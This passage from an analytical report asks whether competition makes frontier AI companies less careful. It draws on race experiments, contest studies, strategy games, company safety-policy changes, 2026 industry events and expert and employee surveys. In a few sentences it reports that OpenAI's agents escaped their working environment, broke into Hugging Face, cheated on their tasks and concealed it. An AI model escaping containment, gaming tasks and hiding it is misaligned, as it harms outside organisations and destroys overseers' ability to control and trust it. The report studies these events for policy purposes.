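- Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players get 50 points each.
- A player who wins or ties may then suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race.

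The chance of a setback depends on how often the player chose Unsafe:

chance of setback = maximum risk × (Unsafe choices / rounds played).

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Here is a possible race between players A and B:

| Round | A | B | Steps so far (A, B) | Points so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5, 1 | 2.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3, 2.5 | 4.4, 2.6 |
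| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6, 6.5 | 6.6, 8.4 |

If the race ends here, B wins with 108.4 points, and A keeps 6.6 points for certain. With a maximum risk of 60%, B has a 36% chance of losing all its points, so the win is worth about 69 points on average. If B had chosen Safe in round 5, the players would have tied. B would have had 57 points and a 24% chance of losing them all, so the tie would have been worth about 43 points to B on average.

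B benefited from the last Unsafe choice, but at this level of risk, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect only about 27 points each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. These are the incentives behind the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues described.

### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, meaning they recorded them before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

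Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had asked each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Players who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10% later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people respond to danger when the difference in risk is large enough. But the gap in how often players chose Unsafe was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played at different times and differed in other ways. For example, 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

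### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. For players who had themselves chosen Safe in that round, the fullest version of the analysis estimated a coefficient of 0.607 for the rival's choice. This means that a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (*e*^0.607), which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

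The evidence on falling behind is much weaker, even though it features in the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that assumed a lead had the same effect in all situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. This may be because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so many of the leaders were already inclined to choose it.

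All of these findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests and there is nothing to find, on average one will still pass the usual 5% threshold, so a result with a *p*-value of 0.048 could easily be due to chance.

The response to a rival is less likely to be luck, since its *p*-value in the same analysis was 0.002. But it was smaller in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, where a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by only about 1.3 and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). That analysis allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play, which may hide part of the response. The researchers also warn that each choice depends on everything that has happened so far in the race, so the association does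 not prove that players were reacting to the rival's last move. An experiment could test this by pairing people with a computer program that chooses at random.

### Why copying can pay

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players tend to imitate whoever earns more. The model has four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe: start with Safe, then copy the rival's previous choice.
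- Conditionally Antisocial Safe: start with Unsafe, then copy the rival's previous choice.

When earnings strongly influence whom players imitate, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe does not last at any of these levels, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

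Copying can be profitable in the model even for someone who dislikes risk, which is a possible reason for doing it. But in the version that fits the data best, earnings have very little influence on which strategies spread. The model is not independent evidence that people copy, because the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had played. It also cannot support the claim about falling behind, since none of the four strategies depends on who is ahead.

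Conditionally Safe does well at 90% partly because only winners and tied players can suffer a setback. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and loses, but keeps a small, certain income. The rule is unrealistic because losing a real AI race would not protect a company from a catastrophe that the winner caused.

### Contests with more or less competition

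Every player in the AI race experiment had one rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round, whatever the rival did, so players had a reason to choose it besides winning the race.

Other researchers have varied the amount of competition. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave 192 Norwegian students 100 tokens in each of 15 rounds and let them bet any number of them in a lottery. A bet had an 80% chance of losing and a 20% chance of paying out four times the stake, or ten times in one version. The player in each group with the most tokens after the lottery won a cash prize.

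The best strategy was to bet nothing, whatever a player's attitude to risk. In a group of four, a player who bets less than the other three wins if none of them wins the lottery, which has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of happening. Yet players placed a bet about 70% of the time.

Players also took more risk when they faced more competition. The average bet was about 18 tokens with one rival and 37 with three. When players also learned the winner's total after each round, the average rose to about 51. A higher winning total in one round led the other players to bet more in the next, much as players in the AI race experiment tended to choose Unsafe after a rival did.

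This is better evidence that competition causes risk-taking, because the researchers changed the competition themselves. It also suggests how a leaderboard could make people less careful. People who hear only the winner's total learn how well one lucky gambler did, but not about everyone whose gamble failed, so gambling looks more successful than it is.

*The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests with two and eight players and varied how much a difference in performance affected the chance of winning. Players were especially prone to take risks when they had many rivals and performance mattered a lot. This fits the formal models in which a race is more dangerous when a small lead is decisive.

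Some of the risk-taking in these contests may have little to do with rivalry. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024) attributes it partly to a taste for risk and partly to short-sighted reasoning about the opponent. Many of the Norwegian students may have failed to work out the best strategy. Some of them learned during the most competitive version, where the share who bet nothing rose from under 10% in the first rounds to just over 30% in the last. A frontier company has more time to think than the students did, and more people to notice a mistake.

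### Who tries hardest

Experiments on patent races measure how much people invest to win, and they have not generally shown that falling behind makes people try harder. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 races with 94 players. The first player to collect 16 points of "knowledge" won a prize, and in each round a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points of effort at increasing cost. Tied players invested an average of about 1.7 points per round, leaders 1.5, and followers 0.9. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

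*Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) found that investment was highest when rivals were close together. In most versions of the experiment, one player tended to settle into a lasting lead. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the AI race experiment. Effort in a patent race costs money, so a follower who expects to lose can save by giving up. In the AI race, unsafe development earned more points immediately and helped a player catch up, so a follower had little reason to stop. A trailing AI company might react either way, depending on whether it thinks it can still catch up and what that would cost. A company in a close race could also try harder without being careless, for example by spending more on research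 without cutting its safety tests.

A public ranking can reduce effort. In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022), 96 students competed in pairs over ten periods. In each period a student could pay $1 to draw a random score, and the student with the highest score at the end won $10. Pairs made an average of 8.5 draws when each student knew only their own score, but 7.5 when a leaderboard showed the best score so far. Students who were behind kept drawing more often than those who were ahead, but a high leading score discouraged both.

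This may not apply to AI benchmarks, because Hudja and colleagues calculate that a leaderboard would increase effort in a long enough contest. They also cite Lemus and Marshall, who used data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. In Lemus and Marshall's simulations, leaderboards increased the number of entries and improved the winning ones. Competition on AI benchmarks has no fixed end, so it is probably more like the longer contests.

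### Strategy games with AI experts

Students and online volunteers may behave differently from people who understand AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising held between 2020 and 2024. In at least 10 sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

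Four teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team takes up to two political actions and divides its research effort between capabilities and safety. Teams can keep some of their moves secret. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

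The companies almost always raced when their research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but those close to building the most advanced AI often ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy this AI whether it wanted to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

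Agreements to slow down or develop AI together were rare, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity secretly broke them. Teams sometimes paused before anyone had reached the most advanced AI, and this often led to better outcomes. In almost every game, at least one team became an advocate for safety.

The finding about delay is striking because so many of the players knew the dangers well. But players have little to gain by waiting in the last turn, since the game is about to end and a bad dice roll will hurt nobody. The rules also encouraged a race, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would pull ahead of governments unless the governments acted early. Facilitators decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions.

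The evidence consists mainly of the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the paper with a fourth researcher. They had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games. The game had no version without rivals for comparison. The games are useful for finding ways a race could go wrong, but they cannot show how likely each one is.

### From players to companies

The stakes in the AI race experiment differed from those companies face, which limits what the results show about companies. The prize was £2, and a setback cost the winner only their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm people outside the company that caused it. Some people would be more careful if others could get hurt, but a company that bears only part of the damage has less financial reason to be careful. The experiment does not show which effect would be stronger.

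Players also saw exactly what their rival had chosen in the previous round and how much risk the rival had built up. AI companies can see when a rival releases a model and how it scores, but they often cannot tell how carefully the rival tested it. A company might mistake a rival's better research for carelessness and cut its own testing in response. If companies copy each other, as the players seemed to, credible evidence that a rival was taking precautions could make them more careful, and news that a rival had skipped a test could make them less careful.

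The players were anonymous and could not negotiate, whereas the heads of AI companies know each other and can talk. *Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest* reports an experiment in which groups competed for a prize. Giving each group a leader tended to make the groups invest more in beating each other, except when the rival leaders could communicate. Talking may therefore make a race less intense, though the broken agreements in Intelligence Rising suggest that it is not always enough.

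Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 patent-race experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped as they approached the finish. If companies behave the same way, an agreement to slow down would be easiest to reach while they are level and far from the capability they all want, and most likely to collapse just before one of them achieves it.

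## How AI companies have acted under competition

AI companies compete for far more than the £2 at stake in the race experiment. Since 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their written safety policies to take account of less careful competitors. It is harder to prove that rivalry caused a particular decision. Frontier companies have made both careful and careless decisions during years of close competition, so the timing of a decision is weak evidence that rivalry caused it.

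### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological and chemical weapons. When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to:

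- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for this is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm but still hinder honest users.

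The weakness of this clause is that the least careful company sets the minimum level of safeguards. If several developers had the same clause, one reckless release would let all the others relax their safeguards to just above the reckless company's level, and a worse release would let them relax again. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition is met. Any single company's adjustment may also look small compared with the danger the rival has already created.

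Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and also that the same update made testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. That change lowered a requirement immediately, whatever rivals did, while the clause only allows OpenAI to lower requirements later. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition might weaken its safeguards, but not that competition has done so. If OpenAI ever used the clause, the promised public acknowledgement would be unusually clear evidence that a rival's conduct had made a company less careful.

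### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

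On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of its voluntary AI safety policy, which it described as an update after more than two years of experience (Anthropic, 2026). The new version dropped the promise to pause. Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic explained that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. Anthropic also argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could be less safe.

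Other people at the company gave similar reasons. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member said the new policy let the company respond more flexibly instead of binding it in advance.

This is the best evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment, because Anthropic itself named its competitors as a reason. It may have had other reasons, since a fixed trigger is hard to apply when nobody can measure precisely whether a model has crossed it, and blaming competitors looks better than admitting that a pause would upset investors. But if Anthropic had only wanted a more flexible policy, it would not have needed to mention competitors.

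Whether the argument for dropping the pledge is sound depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals. Suppose that only the leading company's system can cause a disaster, with a 5% chance if a careful company leads and a 20% chance if a rival does. A pause would let the careful company cut its own figure to 3%, but it might lose the lead. If *q* is the chance that it stays ahead, the risk after a pause, in per cent, is

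3*q* + 20(1 − *q*).

This is below 5% only if *q* is greater than about 88%, so the company should pause only when it is fairly sure of keeping its lead. If the rival's figure were 6% instead of 20%, pausing would be worthwhile whenever *q* was above one third. In Gan's model, where the companies are equally careful, one company's restraint lowers the risk even though its rivals keep going. Every company is tempted to see itself as the careful one, and if they all reason as Anthropic did, none will pause.

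The new policy also added duties, including a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports suggests that such disclosure can be useful. But while outsiders can learn about a danger from a report, it doesn't give the company time to reduce that danger, as a pause would have.

The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Its changelog lists four more revisions between April and July 2026, compared with three in the two years after the policy first appeared. Such frequent revisions may reflect diligence, since the models were also changing quickly, but they also mean that a company under pressure can rewrite a voluntary policy within weeks.

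When Anthropic dropped its pledge, it removed one obstacle to carelessness in advance, which is different from skipping a pause that the pledge would have required. To show that the company then acted carelessly, one would need a case in which the old policy would have stopped it and the new one did not.

### Testing times and the pace of releases

The Decoder noted reports that, by the time OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Shorter reviews are closer to the carelessness that Askell and colleagues predicted than a change to a promise about testing is, because they affect the testing itself.

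A shorter review can be as good as a longer one. The new framework relied on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, and a computer can do in a day what used to take people weeks. But some dangers take a long time to find. The project-planning exercise with Mythos 5.2, for example, needed specialists to take part and then others to grade the results. If a company cuts its testing time from months to days, it is most likely to rush or drop tests like this one.

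Release dates are easier to observe than testing times. On 18 November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. The average gap between releases was about two and a third weeks. But a company can test several models at once. If Google started testing each model 12 weeks before its launch, it could keep up this pace with about five models in testing at any time. Frequent launches therefore show that the testers are busy, but not that they have less time for each model. The launches may also include different sizes or versions of one underlying model, which would make them even weaker evidence of how fast capabilities are growing.

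A long test sets a company back relative to its rivals, and the setback grows as progress speeds up. Companies are therefore more tempted to shorten tests than they used to be, even if they have become no greedier or more reckless.

Companies often launch models within days of each other by chance, so close timing alone does not show that one was reacting to another. Suppose a company has two rivals, each of which releases 12 models a year at random times. Any launch by the company then has about a 37% chance of coming within a week after a rival's (1 − *e*^(−24 × 7/365)). To show that companies react to each other's launches, a researcher would have to find that close launches happen more often than this and rule out shared causes, such as new chips reaching all three companies in the same month.

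Even a clear pattern in launch dates would not show whether competition had compromised safety. A company might hold back a fully tested model until a rival launches, as a marketing tactic that harms nobody. It would be more informative to compare testing times when a rival has just taken the lead with testing times when no rival has. Companies would have to disclose when each test began and ended, and whether it was cut short. The comparison would also need many launches, because the most capable models get the longest tests and may also provoke the fastest responses.

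### Models that companies held back

A company may delay a model it could sell, even under competition. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the company kept the model from the public because of safety concerns. Anthropic thereby gave up sales of the best hacking model in the world, which was also better than its predecessors at ordinary work.

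Anthropic's decision to withhold the model is good evidence that restraint is possible under competition. It is weaker evidence that companies would show restraint when competition is close, because Anthropic was well ahead at the time, and a clear leader is under less pressure to hurry. Anthropic also published the model's scores, so it could still get credit for building the model.

In June, Anthropic released a successor to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview on several hacking tests. Anthropic may have waited until its safeguards were ready or until a rival came close, and the dates fit both explanations. Its later decisions to loosen the classifiers are ambiguous in the same way.

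Some of the withholding of models in 2026 was involuntary. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the Trump administration applied export controls to Fable and Mythos in June, forcing Anthropic to remove them from public access. The time these models were unavailable because of the controls should not be counted as a measure of Anthropic's caution.

In August the administration also completed a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Such vetting could reduce the pressure to skip tests, since every participant would face a similar delay. But while the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company delayed a launch because of its own caution, a government request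 or a problem with the product.

OpenAI also held back, but only after its AI agents escaped their intended working environment that summer and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that the company responded by pausing parts of its frontier development. The pause was too short to prevent the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. From outside, a pause like this may look like an ordinary gap between launches, so public release dates probably don't show every case of restraint or haste.

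The pause suggests that a company will sometimes stop work during close competition if the danger is concrete and embarrassing enough. However, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, it clearly shows carelessness at a frontier company, but it does not clearly show that competition was the cause, because executives also ignore warnings when they are overconfident, busy or used to false alarms.

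### The calls to slow down in September 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of developing AI faster three days after the company launched Astra. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The following weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for "pacing the frontier". Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed people throughout the industry, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about extinction.

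Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official whom the Council interviewed, thinks "pacing" appeals to the companies because many people in the industry believe that someone will eventually build any technology that can be built. On that view, an indefinite pause is hopeless, but slowing development somewhat might give people time to work out protections. He describes the companies' situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

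Martin's description differs slightly from the situation in which Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can work. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if it knows the other will hold back, so assurances are useless unless someone enforces them. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that expects its rival to pace would rather pace too. The September statements fit the second case better, because the companies asked for assurance. But in both cases a company can make such statements without committing to anything, and one that plans to race would also like its rivals to slow down.

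Almost any AI company would support a slowdown out of self-interest. If everyone stops, a company that has just launched a leading model can keep its lead for longer, and one that has fallen behind gets time to catch up. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out on X that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite.

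An action is better evidence of a company's sincerity when the company gives up more by taking it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". AI stocks fell in the week after the calls, so the statements had a financial cost for companies that hoped to list soon. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The delay spared it some scrutiny from the stock market without depriving it of money to build larger models.

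The companies continued to launch products. At the end of September, OpenAI announced a range of more independent AI products, including a personal assistant. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and Google released its series of four models the same autumn. A model released in October had probably been in development for months, so these launches do not prove that the companies ignored their own advice. Determining whether they slowed down would require knowing how much computing power they gave to capability research from September onwards. METR had hoped to get similar information from Anthropic when it asked how the company divided its compute.

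### The White House Accord

The only joint commitment to come out of that month was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. It is a single page long. As Gan sets out its terms, each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological or chemical threats.
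2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called the agreement voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and does not require anyone to publish the audits. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in future. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

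The Accord sets no limit on speed, although the heads of several signatory companies had called for a slowdown less than three weeks earlier. One would expect this if rivalry were the main obstacle to a slowdown. An audit costs every signatory about the same and leaves their relative positions unchanged, whereas a company that honoured a speed limit could be overtaken by one that cheated.

But the companies could not write whatever they liked. Trump had promised on the morning of the signing not to "stifle" AI, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said earlier in the month, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The companies may have left out a speed limit because the government did not want one, even if they all did.

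Competition law is another possible obstacle. Rivals who agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel, whatever their motives. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. American guidance allows regulators to weigh the benefits of some joint standards against their harm to competition, so an agreement on the pace of development might be allowed. But a company's lawyers would probably advise against trying one without government support. This gives companies a legitimate reason to ask governments to impose a slowdown instead of arranging one themselves.

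Nvidia, one of the six signatories, sells chips to the others, so it benefits when they spend more on computing. Microsoft took part in the White House's August meeting on the framework for vetting models but did not sign. No Chinese developer signed either, so even a strict speed limit with the same signatories would have left out some competitors.

The outside audits are the part of the Accord most likely to change how the companies compete, because they could show each signatory that its rivals were doing their safety work. The Accord does not guarantee this, because an auditor's findings can stay inside the audited company. The choice of auditor is also a problem. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes distrust of some independent evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share some of its funders.

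### Other reasons to hurry

Competition is one of several pressures on a frontier AI company, and most of the others would remain if it had no close competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Mills reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years, and the developers will have to earn a return on their share. A monopolist with the same debts and shareholders would also want to release better models soon.

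Pressure from investors and from rivals is hard to separate, though. Shareholders worry about a delay mainly because customers may go elsewhere. Mills notes that the companies want to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and can be cheaper to run. If customers had no alternative, a company could make them wait for a safety test and lose little except time. Investors would still want their money sooner, but fear of losing the market plausibly matters more than impatience, as Gan assumes in the model.

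Competition with China mostly explains what the American government has done. Bessent also said that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. That would be a reason for a government to refuse to limit the pace of AI development even if there were only one American developer. Competition with China explains less about why American companies compete with one another for the same customers. A government that cared only about staying ahead of China might prefer that its companies share their research and safety work.

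The companies may also believe that AI will do a great deal of good. Someone who expects it to cure diseases will see every month of delay as harmful, and someone who thinks the risks are manageable will not see speed as careless. Akshay Krishnaswamy, the chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out how to expand these systems safely. This belief could explain much of the haste at companies whose leaders share it. It does not explain Anthropic's change of policy well, because Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, not that a pause would delay the benefits.

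These explanations lead to different predictions about what a company would do if its rivals slowed down. A company driven by rivalry would slow down too once it could check that the others had, while one driven by investors, China or hopes for the technology would carry on and widen its lead. The calls of September 2026 could have led to a test of these predictions, but the Accord gave nobody a way to check how fast another company was moving.

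### How much of this is about benchmarks

Hardly any of these decisions mention benchmark rank, and three of them would make sense even if there were no public leaderboards. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival releases a dangerous system with weak safeguards, regardless of its benchmark rank. Anthropic's argument was about competitors who train and deploy powerful systems without strong protections. The Accord's controls are about what models can do and whether they behave as intended.

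Benchmark scores may still matter indirectly. Mills writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are under pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations, and benchmark results are one of the quickest ways to show that a model is better. PitchBook cited such a result when it rated Anthropic's advantage over its competitors. A company could therefore rush out a model because investors expect a visible improvement, even if it doesn't care about the leaderboard itself.

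In the one measured case where benchmark rank and safety directly conflicted, Anthropic chose safety. It left Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards on and accepted a lower Terminal-Bench score as a result. Anthropic gave up less than the lower score suggests, because it could still advertise the higher score of Mythos 5.1.

The break-in at Hugging Face is more closely tied to scores than any of the companies' policies are, though it did not result from competition between companies. According to Martin, OpenAI's agents escaped to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed it. This resembles the reward hacking in the public experiments, but the damage there was a misleading number that the organisers could correct by rerunning the code, while these agents broke into another organisation's systems.

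## What experts, company staff and critics say

The public record rarely shows why a company made a decision, so it helps to hear from people who study AI companies or work in them. They mostly discuss whether rivalry makes companies careless and say little about whether the field rewards benchmark gains above other goals.

### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in each round, and between rounds they see everyone's ratings and anonymous reasons and may change their answers. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. The organisers invited some people directly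 or on a colleague's recommendation, and others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could trace, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states in a race release unsafe systems. It was among the five with the highest average severity:

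| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe under current practices | Chance with cost-effective safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are nearly tied, but the experts thought safety measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half. One panellist thought developers could reduce the competitive pressure fairly easily, for example by setting up a jointly owned insurer that held them all to minimum standards. When all the experts could name three top concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices.

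The experts behind these averages disagreed widely. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and only 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. The 95% confidence interval for their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. If all 68 answered, that implies their answers had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points (4.8/1.96 × √68). Since nobody can give a chance below zero, most probably answered well below the 16.6% average, while a minority answered far above it.

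A "catastrophe" in this study can also be milder than the word suggests. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, the total loss would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole was flourishing.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, and that worried people may be more likely to volunteer. The definition of competitive dynamics that the experts received is a bigger problem for the claim about carelessness, because it already described racing as increasing the risk of unsafe releases. The experts were therefore estimating how much harm such a race would do, not whether competition makes companies less careful. The definition also covered both companies and states, so the ratings cannot show whether the experts worried more about races between companies or between states.

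The panel is also not fully independent of the theory and experiments on AI races. Saeri and colleagues cite the papers by Armstrong and colleagues and by Askell and colleagues, and one of Saeri's many co-authors, The Anh Han, also co-wrote the paper on the AI race experiment.

### The employees' statement

Only nine members of the panel said they worked for a frontier company. Many more employees have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing.

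The AI workers described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later and did not want a pause.

The statement has grown to 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. These leaders help run the competition, so their admission that it discourages slowing down is valuable evidence. But a company can refuse to slow down and still complete all its safety tests, so the statement supports only part of the claim about carelessness.

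Some of the signatories' comments go further. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from its first day, preserves 70 of the comments. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that competition was pushing all the AI companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he had seen the pace put pressure on companies to cut corners on safety, though he did not think progress was dangerously fast yet. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks.

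Insiders like these can know things outsiders can't, such as whether a manager cut a test short after a rival's launch. But none of the three describes a particular test that a company shortened or skipped, so nobody can check their claims against other evidence.

The signatories are not a random sample of employees. On the first day, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, compared with 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The list does not show how many people read the statement and declined to sign, whether because they disagreed with it, feared for their jobs or had some other reason. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names, which suggests that at least some expected signing to hurt them in some way.

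Other employees may have signed because their bosses did. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company might welcome a statement in which its staff attribute its speed to competition and ask the government for a solution.

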